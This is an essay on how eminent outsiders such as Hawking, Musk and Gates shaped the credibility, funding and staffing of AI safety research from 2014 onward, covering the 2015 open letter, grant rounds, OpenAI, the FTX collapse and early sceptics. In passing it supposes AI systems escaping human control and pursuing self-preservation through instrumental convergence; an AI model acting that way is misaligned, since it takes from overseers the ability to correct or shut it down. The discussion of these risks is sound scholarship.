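# How outside-field authority has helped and hurt the credibility of AI safety research

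## Who counts as an outsider in AI safety, and what would it mean for their word to help?

AI safety research aims to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including the loss of human control over them. Much of it concerns the alignment problem, which *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* describes as the problem of designing AI systems that follow their users' intentions and behave beneficially. Part of the field studies existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects.

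In 2014, almost all AI safety work took place at two organisations, which together spent $1.75 million, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). One was the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The other was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, whose technical programme put little emphasis on deep learning, the training of large neural networks that was then transforming the rest of AI. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, later put each institute's budget at about $1 million a year. Neither institute was a computer science department, and the field had little academic standing. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history posted on the forum LessWrong, counts 24 new organisations founded in 2024 alone.

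In May 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote in the British newspaper *The Independent* that there was little serious research on the dangers of advanced AI outside four non-profit institutes. Russell is a computer scientist. The other three were physicists, and Hawking was one of the most famous scientists alive. Entrepreneurs, Nobel laureates and religious leaders have since added their own warnings, and other eminent people have dismissed the danger. Whether their word helps depends on what they know about the subject and on what counts as help.

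### Specialists, outsiders and the people who listen to them

A specialist is someone who has published research in the field a claim belongs to. A seismologist is a specialist on whether a fault is likely to slip. An outsider is someone eminent in one field, or in public life, who speaks on a claim from another field. If the same seismologist wins a Nobel Prize and then warns the public about a vaccine, the seismologist is an outsider. Whether someone is an outsider therefore depends on the claim. Outside-field authority is the weight that listeners give the vaccine warning because of the seismologist's work on earthquakes. An endorsement is any public act of support for a claim or a field, such as a signature, a speech or a gift of money.

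Publication is a convenient test because anyone can check it, but it is only a proxy for knowledge. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) defined an intellectual expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs in a domain, has more true beliefs (or fewer false ones) than the vast majority of people, and can use that knowledge to answer new questions. He distinguished this from a "reputational expert", someone widely believed to be an expert, whether or not the belief is correct. Outside-field authority is a hazard because people can carry their reputation into a new subject more easily than their knowledge.

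Goldman also gave an example that applies to eminent outsiders. A man sits in a parked car with his eyes closed and hears someone describe the make and colour of each passing vehicle. He has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and finds that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Goldman's point is that a listener who didn't see an event can still check whether a witness had the ability and opportunity to see it. A great physicist has shown exceptional ability, but the listener still needs to find out whether the physicist has studied the AI safety question at hand.

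Philosophers disagree about whether the role of experts is to give laypeople information they lack or to advance their discipline. Croce defends the second view in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*. Defining specialists by their published research fits that view, and it excludes the well-read populariser. Grundmann notes in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* that Goldman called the populariser's kind of knowledge "weak expertise", meaning a command of the literature in a field. Many outsiders who have spoken about AI have had some weak expertise, and some have had none.

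Someone who is not an expert can still be worth listening to. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) treats expertise as a threshold a person must meet, and epistemic authority as a relation between two people, one of whom is much better placed to reach the truth on some matter. On that view, Hawking could have been an authority on AI for a newspaper reader who had never thought about it, but not for Russell.

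Deference means adopting a belief because someone else holds it, without judging the arguments yourself. A patient who takes a blood-pressure drug on a cardiologist's advice, without reading the trials, is sensibly deferring. But according to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), people defer to those they *perceive* as more capable. Deference therefore follows reputation, even when reputation doesn't match knowledge.

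Forecasters are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they turn out to be right. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which they give a 70% chance of rain. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction this way, because it concerns a single event, and no one would be alive to check the forecast if the event happened. Others have to judge a forecaster's calibration on such a question indirectly, from their record on related questions whose answers are known.

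### Why AI risk has no obvious experts

Machine learning researchers build systems that learn from data, and they know how those systems work. Whether the systems will wreck an economy or escape human control also depends partly on firms, governments and the pace of invention. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, wrote in *AI Timelines* that these topics have no "field" of experts devoted to them. He broke the question of when transformative AI might arrive into smaller ones and listed the disciplines each would need. Comparing AI models with brains takes neuroscience as well as AI, and judging whether economic growth could explode takes growth economics and economic history. He likened relying only on AI builders for such forecasts to asking oil or solar companies to forecast climate change, because builders have part of the picture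 but forecasting is a different activity from building.

Karnofsky had a stake in the conclusion, since the argument answers people who would wait for an expert consensus before acting. But the largest survey of AI researchers supports the premise. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues and described them as experts in AI research, "not AI forecasting". Only 10.3% said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

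The answers also shifted with the wording. Respondents estimated when it would be feasible for unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities in fixed future years gave answers that implied 34 years. Asking about automating all *occupations* rather than all *tasks* moved the date from 2047 to 2116. Such large shifts suggest that respondents did not have a firm grasp of the timing.

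If AI researchers are not the experts, the estimate depends largely on who is asked instead. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 exercise by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who asked several groups for the chance that AI will drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, was 0.38%. Specialists in AI gave 3%, and a group of 15 specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%, about twelve times the superforecasters' figure. Self-selection may explain part of this gap. Commenters in a forum discussion, *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, pointed out that people who already rate the danger high are more likely to become AI safety specialists, and that forecasters may be self-selected in the opposite direction. Grace and colleagues found a hint of the same problem among their own respondents. Those who had thought a lot about the question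 gave a median extinction risk of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little, perhaps because thinking about it worried them or because they were already worried and so thought about it more.

Even the survey's choice of questions is disputed. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined to take part because many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Open Philanthropy was one of the survey's two funders. Both facts matter to a reader who treats the survey as a neutral measure of the profession's views, though neither makes the answers wrong.

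AI safety researchers and other machine learning experts each have some grounds to call the other group outsiders, because each lacks some of the other's knowledge. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with machine learning training or experience and found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with quite different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, and arguments for existential risk rely heavily on it. The safety researchers in the sample knew less about the harder concepts in machine learning. Field connects this split to the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between engineers, who start from the faults of existing systems and work upwards, and a more philosophical school, which reasons about very advanced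 systems and tolerates thought experiments that no current system could carry out.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it, but the data are too limited to support this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was weak (0.23 in size), only about one in ten invitees responded, and roughly ten respondents were safety researchers. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who think a line of argument is unpromising have little reason to learn its vocabulary.

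The table places five speakers on the scale from outsider to specialist for each of two claims. The technical claim is that current training methods cannot guarantee that a neural network adopts the goal its designers intended. The forecast is that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

| Speaker | Technical claim | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Hawking, theoretical physicist | Outsider | Outsider |
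| An economist who studies growth | Outsider | Specialist on one component, the economic effects of automation |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Outsider with a command of the literature | Nearest to a specialist, having published on the question itself |
| Stuart Russell, computer scientist | Specialist in AI, though less in neural networks | Partial: has published on keeping AI under control |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | Specialist | Partial: knows the technology, but not the economics or politics |

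Hinton far outranks Bostrom on the training of networks, but Bostrom has the longer publication record on extinction by 2100, where nobody has a record of correct forecasts. These placings are rough and open to dispute, but a single ranking of the five would be wrong for at least one of the claims. Some people are still better informed than others about forecasts. Grace and colleagues argue that familiarity with the technology puts AI researchers among the people best placed to make educated guesses, and that averages of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate. A sensible listener would give each speaker most weight on the part of the forecast that the speaker has studied.

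### Attention, credibility and accuracy

An endorsement can change the attention a claim gets, the credibility of its source, and the accuracy of people's beliefs. Attention is how many people notice the claim. Credibility is how willing an audience is to believe the source, whether or not the source is right. Accuracy is how closely people's confidence matches what the evidence warrants. Campaigners and journalists often speak as if all three rise and fall together.

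When the Future of Humanity Institute announced the 2014 article on its website, it attributed the warning to Hawking, an outsider, and did not mention Russell, the only author who had spent a career in AI. The institute knew which of them was the specialist. Naming Hawking was probably good publicity, but the notice left out the most useful fact about the article's authorship, which was that an AI specialist had signed it.

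A warning can get attention from one audience and have little credibility with another. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of the AI researchers who answered the question thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. The question did not mention celebrities, so the result cannot show that famous endorsers caused this opinion. But it does suggest that machine learning researchers tend to be sceptical of a physicist's warning, even if newspaper readers receive it well.

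A persuasive source also doesn't necessarily change minds. Field had participants read one of four short texts and rate their agreement with nine statements about AI before and after. They found a passage by Russell the most plausible and convincing, but their beliefs shifted too little to distinguish from chance. With 87 people spread over four texts, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

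An outsider's word can also make AI safety research more credible while making the public's beliefs less accurate. Suppose the evidence justifies a 5% chance of catastrophe, and a newspaper reader who has hardly considered the matter puts it at 1%. If a Nobel laureate's warning persuades the reader that the chance is 60%, AI safety research has gained a believer, but the reader is much further from the truth than before. A dismissal from an equally famous person might have left the reader at 1%, which would not have helped the field but would have misled the reader less. "Helping AI safety" can therefore mean helping the researchers or helping the public judge them correctly, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other. The mathematics of testimony addresses how much a listener should change their estimate after hearing an outsider.

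### Comparing cases

Famous scientists spoke outside their fields about nuclear weapons, genetics and the climate long before they spoke about AI. Four questions make such episodes comparable:

1. Who spoke, and from what field?
2. What exactly did they claim?
3. How did the claim fare against later evidence?
4. What happened to the standing of the field and of the speaker?

Three physicists and a computer scientist wrote the 2014 article, but they were not disinterested. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the four institutes the article named (University of Cambridge, 2014). A reader who counted each signature as an independent judgement would therefore have overestimated the article's independent support.

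They also made very different kinds of claims. People could check the claim that little serious research existed outside a few institutes, and the later tally by AI Impacts supports it, though that tally left out mainstream computer science on related problems. The claim that AI might be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity remains unsettled, and budget figures can't settle it. An outsider can therefore be right that a problem is neglected but wrong about its size. The effect of the article and later endorsements on the field's standing should show in grants and recruitment over the next few years.

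## What did the famous endorsements of 2014 and 2015 bring in money and researchers?

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit little more than a year old, chose 37 teams to share about $7 million for research on keeping AI safe. That was four times what the field's two main organisations had spent in 2014. Most of the money came from Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and it arrived after several famous people had warned that AI might one day be catastrophic. The donors' own accounts only partly support the idea that these warnings brought in the money.

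### The warnings, May 2014 to January 2015

The first warning, an article in The Independent whose headline began "Stephen Hawking", started from a new Hollywood film about AI. The editors' headline presented the text as Hawking's own words, although he had three co-authors. Three of the four were physicists, and their expertise covered one step of the argument, that no law of physics stops matter from computing better than a human brain. For the more important step, that a machine of superhuman intelligence could keep improving its own design, they relied on the mathematician Irving Good, who had proposed it in 1965. They called such an explosive transition possible but gave no date or probability.

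Later that summer Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could pursue goals its designers never intended, and that people might be unable to stop it. Musk recommended the book to his Twitter followers in August 2014. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed it favourably in the academic journal *Futures*.

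On 24 October 2014, Musk spoke at an aerospace symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) reported his best-remembered remark from the event. The fuller quotation in Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) is more cautious. Asked about AI by an audience member, he said that if he were to guess at humanity's biggest existential threat, "it's probably that". Headlines reported the threat but left out that he was guessing. Musk was an entrepreneur with no published AI research, though he had been an early investor in the AI company DeepMind.

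Hawking's best-known warning came in December and, like the May article, was about what could happen. BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes him as saying that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about an upgrade to his speech system, which contained a simple form of AI. According to Associated Press' *Hawking* (2014), he called such primitive forms useful and saw danger only in machines that could surpass humans, which would redesign themselves faster than humans could evolve.

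At the end of January 2015, a Reddit user asked Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, how much of a threat superintelligence would be. According to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence*, Gates expected machines first to take over many jobs, which would be good if people managed it well, and a few decades later to become intelligent enough to worry about. He gave no new argument and supported his view by saying that he agreed with Musk "and some others", so his answer was hardly independent evidence.

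Gates, Hawking and Musk each made their remarks in answer to questions from people other than the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* therefore oversimplified when it traced the remarks to Tegmark as the single organiser. But the speakers did belong to a small circle. Hawking and Tegmark advised the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, and so did Musk, as CSER (2015) noted when it announced his donation. Tegmark's own, more deliberate efforts were a private conference and a public letter.

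### A letter that AI researchers could sign

The conference took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to *The future of artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, the Future of Life Institute organised it with CSER, using money from Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded both institutes and made his fortune at Skype. Although an outsider paid for the meeting, specialists dominated its planning. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the scientific committee, including Stuart Russell, the three founders of DeepMind, Google's director of research and the president of the main international AI conference. Only Tegmark and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson came from other fields.

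The organisers kept the press out and barred participants from repeating each other's remarks without permission. They gave one session each to the economy, the law, and the prospects for human-level AI. The fourth session was about whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction, and Musk spoke in it with Bostrom, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman. Researchers could attend the whole event without endorsing its most speculative part.

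The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the open letter that followed, was similarly cautious. It said that AI was progressing steadily, that the benefits could be huge, and that more research should go into making AI systems "robust and beneficial". An attached list of research topics ranged from computer security to economics. The letter does not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". AFP reported that its concerns included losing control of AI systems and liability for driverless cars.

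The letter was probably worded this way because a request for research could win far more signatures than a forecast. AI researchers disagreed about whether human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and many thought the subject a distraction, but they could agree that machines should do what their designers want. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, signed the letter and told a symposium that December that he saw no reason to build an instinct for self-preservation into machines. Because the text was so broad, a signature showed that someone thought safety research was worthwhile but revealed almost nothing about how dangerous they thought AI was.

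More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the total eventually passed 11,000. The institute listed the specialists first. Russell heads its list of prominent signatories, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among the first fifteen, and Tallinn, Musk and Hawking come 36th, 37th and 46th. On 12 January the news agency AFP put the famous names first, as the Future of Humanity Institute's notice about the May article had done. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) names Hawking, Tallinn and Musk and describes the rest as "top minds" from universities and companies. It leaves out Tom Dietterich, then president of the leading association of AI researchers.

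The organisers presented the letter differently to the profession. When *AI Magazine* reprinted it at the end of the year as *Letter to the Editor* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), the byline listed ten people, all AI researchers or founders of AI companies. It no longer included Hawking or Musk.

### Where Musk's $10 million went

On 15 January 2015 Musk promised the institute $10 million. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and he said he agreed with them. By this account the specialists influenced the celebrity, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Musk had read Bostrom's book and called AI a threat months before anyone signed the letter. The signatures probably did not create his concern, but they may have convinced him that there were respectable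 researchers to fund.

The institute then invited proposals, and nearly 300 applicants responded. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the competition as the first set of grants explicitly aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety. Musk contributed up to $6 million to the round, which the institute had to pay out evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. If a good project needed only one year of funding, its share of the money for years two and three would have gone unused. Open Philanthropy, then still a project of GiveWell, added $1,186,000, about a sixth of the final total. Its money paid for projects that would otherwise have gone without funding and made it easier to fund short ones.

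The grants varied widely in size and subject. The largest listed in Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* was $1.5 million for a research centre under Bostrom. University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reported the grant to the Oxford and Cambridge institutes as £1 million and predicted that Bostrom's institute would become the largest in the world working on smarter-than-human machines. Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano each led a project on how machines could learn what people value. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University worked on AI systems that explain their decisions, and Heather Roff studied human control of weapons. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reported a much smaller grant of $49,310, which, together with $8,700 from Oxford, would fund one part-time researcher for about a year.

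Budgets were usually small, and many projects ran for three years on an average of around $60,000 a year, less than the cost of a single graduate student. Expert reviewers had advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and GiveWell suspected that this advice drove away some strong teams from leading institutions. GiveWell also noted that deep learning was under-represented among the winners. In hindsight, this was the round's most serious gap, because the systems that safety researchers now worry about are built with deep learning.

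Two years later the second funder tried to work out what the money had changed. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) is the most careful test of the episode, and its findings are mixed:

- Nine projects looked promising and would probably not have happened without the competition. Four others seemed especially likely to help the field grow.
- Eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, who would quite likely have done similar work anyway.
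- Some of the six policy and strategy projects would probably have gone ahead too.
- About eight projects had been below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy added its share. Six of those went fairly well and two made less progress than expected.

The staff also grew more worried about relabelling, in which a researcher describes existing work as AI safety to win a grant, without changing the work. That makes the headline output of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops hard to interpret, because some of the papers might have been written anyway under another name. Open Philanthropy was judging its own grant, and the Future of Life Institute's staff read the review before publication. Both organisations had reason to want a favourable review, so its admission that much of the work might have happened anyway is more persuasive than its praise.

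The open letter also had an effect well beyond the 37 projects. A programme director at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic science, contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then argued for including similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics such as Russell had more influence over government funders than it had expected. The link from the letter to public research policy is fairly clear in this case, and it came through Russell, a specialist.

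### OpenAI and its billion dollars

The largest sum of 2015 went to OpenAI, a non-profit research company launched in December by Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. In *The AI Wars*, a review of the year for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2015) counted OpenAI's $1 billion among the year's gains for AI safety, along with $15 million for a new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

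OpenAI grew directly out of the worries of rich outsiders. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. The $1 billion announced for OpenAI was only a pledge. In 2024, during a legal fight with Musk, OpenAI wrote that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors, which together is roughly an eighth of the announced sum.

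Even that smaller amount can only loosely be called safety funding. OpenAI employed safety researchers, some of whom developed methods for training AI systems from human feedback that the industry now uses. But it also set off a commercial race by releasing ChatGPT in 2022. Several of its staff had left in 2021 to found Anthropic, promising to take more care, and Anthropic also became a leading developer. Outsider concern therefore helped to create two of the companies whose products safety researchers now study. Whether that made the world safer depends on how Google and others would have behaved without those two companies, which nobody can observe.

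### The donors who stayed

Musk's gift was large for its time, but Open Philanthropy became the field's main funder. It gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025.

Open Philanthropy was sceptical at first. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he first came across the argument about AI risk in 2007 and wondered why so few relevant experts seemed worried. He assumed they had good reasons that they weren't bothering to share. He changed his mind after getting to know machine learning researchers, seeing how people received *Superintelligence* and hearing reports from the Puerto Rico conference, among other things. His summary does not mention Hawking's interview or Musk's comparison of AI to summoning a demon.

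He has said this conversion was a major reason Open Philanthropy took up the cause. It named AI risk a priority in March 2015, two months after the conference. The next year it gave $5.5 million to launch a centre under Russell at Berkeley, its biggest grant in the area until then, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. In 2017 it promised $30 million to OpenAI.

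Two other entrepreneurs became important donors. Tallinn had been supporting safety organisations before Musk spoke at MIT, and since 2019 he has given mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute a large amount of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, which the institute valued at about $665 million. At that valuation, the gift was nearly a hundred times the size of the 2015 grant round.

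The best current tally is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by a platform for charitable grants and updated on 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Background | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advises wealthy donors | $60 million | $200 million |
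| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Pools gifts from over a dozen donors | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | Various | About $32 million | About $138 million |

The rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals are rough, because some money appears twice when one funder gives through another, and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion covers catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving reported $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building up the field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also supports other causes, though 86% of its 2025 money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.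 A cautious estimate is that philanthropists gave around half a billion dollars in 2025.

That is still about 300 times the 2014 figure. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for 2017. Measured this way, spending grew by roughly 70% a year from 2014 to 2017 and at nearly the same rate from 2017 to 2025. The tallies define the field differently, so the similarity between the two rates is partly luck, but the figures look more like the start of sustained growth than a brief surge after the famous warnings. *Funders*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists a single grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, about three times the entire 2015 round.

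### How many people joined

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a LessWrong post, estimates that the field had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research in 2025 and 500 in other work such as policy and advocacy. Its author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. For the 2025 figures, the author checked organisations' staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what the post calls an intuitive guess for each organisation.

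The model's estimate for 2015, about 50 people, is less reliable. A commenter who was in the field then thought the true number was at most 30, and the author agreed that 50 was too high. The estimate is too high because the model assumes every organisation has had its present staff since the day it opened, so DeepMind's 30 safety researchers of 2025 are included in the count for 2010. Another commenter noticed that each new edition of the estimate had also raised the numbers for past years, as the author found people who had been overlooked. If that pattern holds, the 2025 total is too low, perhaps by half or more.

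By any of these figures, the field is at least twenty times larger than it was in 2015. Donations have grown much faster, so money cannot have been the only thing limiting recruitment. Safety research also needs people who can supervise newcomers, and in 2015 there were at most a few dozen such people.

Technical headcount grew slowly from 2010 to about 2020 and quickly afterwards. Growth in policy and advocacy sped up around 2023. The number of scholars listing AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. None of the headcount curves bends noticeably in 2015. The model's shortcut would hide growth inside existing organisations, but a burst of new ones should still be visible.

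Many who welcomed the letter had no intention of changing jobs. Conn wrote that few AI researchers were worried at the start of 2015 and that this "all changed quickly", but Conn worked for the institute behind the campaign and had a reason to see success. At a symposium described in the same article, Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, was glad that others were studying the ethics of AI but did not want to spend his own time on it. A campaign can win that kind of goodwill within a year, but people also need a salary, a supervisor and a problem to solve before they can make a career of the work.

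### Did the endorsements cause the growth?

Part of the growth began before the famous endorsements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded in 2000 and Bostrom's institute in 2005. The main association of AI researchers held a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 and 2009, and the panel's two chairs, Selman and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, later helped organise the Puerto Rico conference. Tallinn, the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees founded CSER in 2012. These people would probably have held a meeting and raised some money without Hawking's interview.

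The list of grant winners supports the same conclusion. At least ten of them had been in Puerto Rico six months earlier, including Russell, Bostrom, Christiano, Evans, Tom Dietterich and Jacob Steinhardt. Musk's money let them do more work on a subject they already knew. Others, such as Veloso and Stefano Ermon of Stanford, are missing from the conference photograph and may have been new to the subject. These researchers are more likely to have been brought in by the grants, but they are also the most likely to have relabelled existing work, since Veloso and Ermon already worked on related problems.

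A stronger rival explanation is that progress in AI itself drew people into safety research. The field's rapid growth after 2020 coincides with the rise of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022. Research on the safety of such models is now one of the three largest branches of technical safety work, and it could not have existed in 2015. One commenter on the headcount post pointed out that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and guessed that the workforce advancing AI was growing by 30 to 40% a year, against 21% for technical safety. If safety research has grown no faster than AI as a whole, the endorsements of 2014 and 2015 may explain little of its growth.

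The timing does not rule out a slower effect, though. A student who read about Hawking at 18 would have been finishing a doctorate in the early 2020s, when the numbers rose sharply. The Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy paid for in 2016 could also train people for years before there was demand for them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a decade in which rich technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take the risk seriously, and so created a supply of staff for AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. Without those earlier grants, the field might have had hardly anyone able to teach the newcomers who arrived after ChatGPT.

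Asking safety researchers what drew them to the field would distinguish between these explanations better than headcounts do, especially if the questions mentioned Hawking and Musk by name. The answers could still understate the endorsements' influence, because people looking back over ten years tend to remember the argument that convinced them and forget the headline that led them to it.

The evidence is best for the effect of the outsiders' money. Musk's gift was nearly six times what the field's main organisations had spent the year before, and Open Philanthropy judged that at least nine projects depended on the competition he paid for. Tallinn's money brought specialists together for a meeting that helped win over the donor that later became the field's largest. The effect of the warnings themselves is much harder to find. The Future of Life Institute evidently thought the names of Gates,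 Musk and Hawking were useful, since it mentioned them when it announced its grants. But Musk and Karnofsky both cited the views of AI researchers, rather than a celebrity's opinion, as a reason for acting.

A reasonable guess is that the endorsements of 2014 and 2015 brought the field its first academic funding a few years earlier than it would otherwise have come. Without them, the field would probably still have grown once language models worked, but from a smaller and less prepared base.

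### The risk of a few rich patrons

A field that grew because of a few rich donors can shrink if they lose their money. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had a physics degree, no record in AI research and, for a time, one of the largest fortunes of anyone under 30. In February 2022 he launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year, with AI safety among its main causes. By September it had committed about $160 million across all its causes.

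The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Bankman-Fried had used customers' deposits to cover his trading firm's losses. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Organisations that had hired people because they were promised a grant learned that they would never receive the rest of it. The administrators of the bankrupt exchange could also demand that some grantees return money they had already received, to repay the exchange's customers. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist organisations, agreed to return about $27 million. The fund's brief life left the field with more people than it could pay for. Those who had left other careers while money was plentiful now competed for what remained, and the surviving funders could reject projects they might have backed a year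 earlier.

The scandal also damaged the movement's reputation. Bankman-Fried had presented his fortune as a means of doing good, and leading effective altruists had appeared with him in public. His fraud had no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but people who had taken the cause more seriously because a brilliant young billionaire supported it now had a reason to take it less seriously.

The field has become somewhat less dependent on its largest patron since then. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of Manifund's total for 2025 and 54% of the amount expected in 2026. But many of the smaller funds draw on the same donors. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round of 2026, Tallinn put up $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29 million. Both are also among the backers of Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round.

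Both were also early investors in Anthropic, as the *Inquirer* reported, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, told the newspaper that many people in the movement risk being too close to AI companies to propose anything that would hurt them. To try to deal with the conflict of interest, Coefficient Giving by default donates its shares in AI companies to a malaria charity. That protects its independence on policy, but several of the field's biggest funders could still become poorer at the same time if AI companies lost much of their value.

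## Why did many machine learning researchers push back?

By the summer of 2015, leading AI researchers had signed the open letter and hundreds of applicants had competed for funding from Musk. Yet in the same months, several of the field's best-known figures told reporters that the famous warnings were nonsense. Some objected to the argument, some to the people making it, and many to both.

### The sceptics, November 2014 to January 2016

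Eighteen days after Musk compared AI to summoning a demon, Rodney Brooks told everyone to relax. Brooks had directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he complained about "high profile people who are in tech but not AI" speculating about malevolent machines. He wrote that a deep learning system can label a picture of a cat without knowing what a cat is, and that a Roomba circles a dirty patch until its sensors stop detecting dirt but does not know that humans exist. A machine that set out to harm people would need intentions, dexterity and a deep understanding of its victims, which Brooks expected to take centuries. In June 2016 he was still arguing that Hawking and Musk were wrong, in WBUR's radio segment *We Hardly Understand Anything* (2016).

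Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google before he joined Baidu, made a widely quoted objection. In a February 2015 interview, published as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". People might settle Mars in a few hundred years, and overcrowding might then be a serious problem, but he thought nobody could usefully work on it yet. By December he was using Alpha Centauri as the example instead, as Krakovna (2015) recalled in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*. Fortune (2016) reported that he told a conference the following March that he had no objection to a committee on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it".

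Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the fear a "Frankenstein complex". He thought it confused intelligence with autonomy, since an intelligent machine need not have goals or a will of its own. Yann LeCun drew the same distinction.

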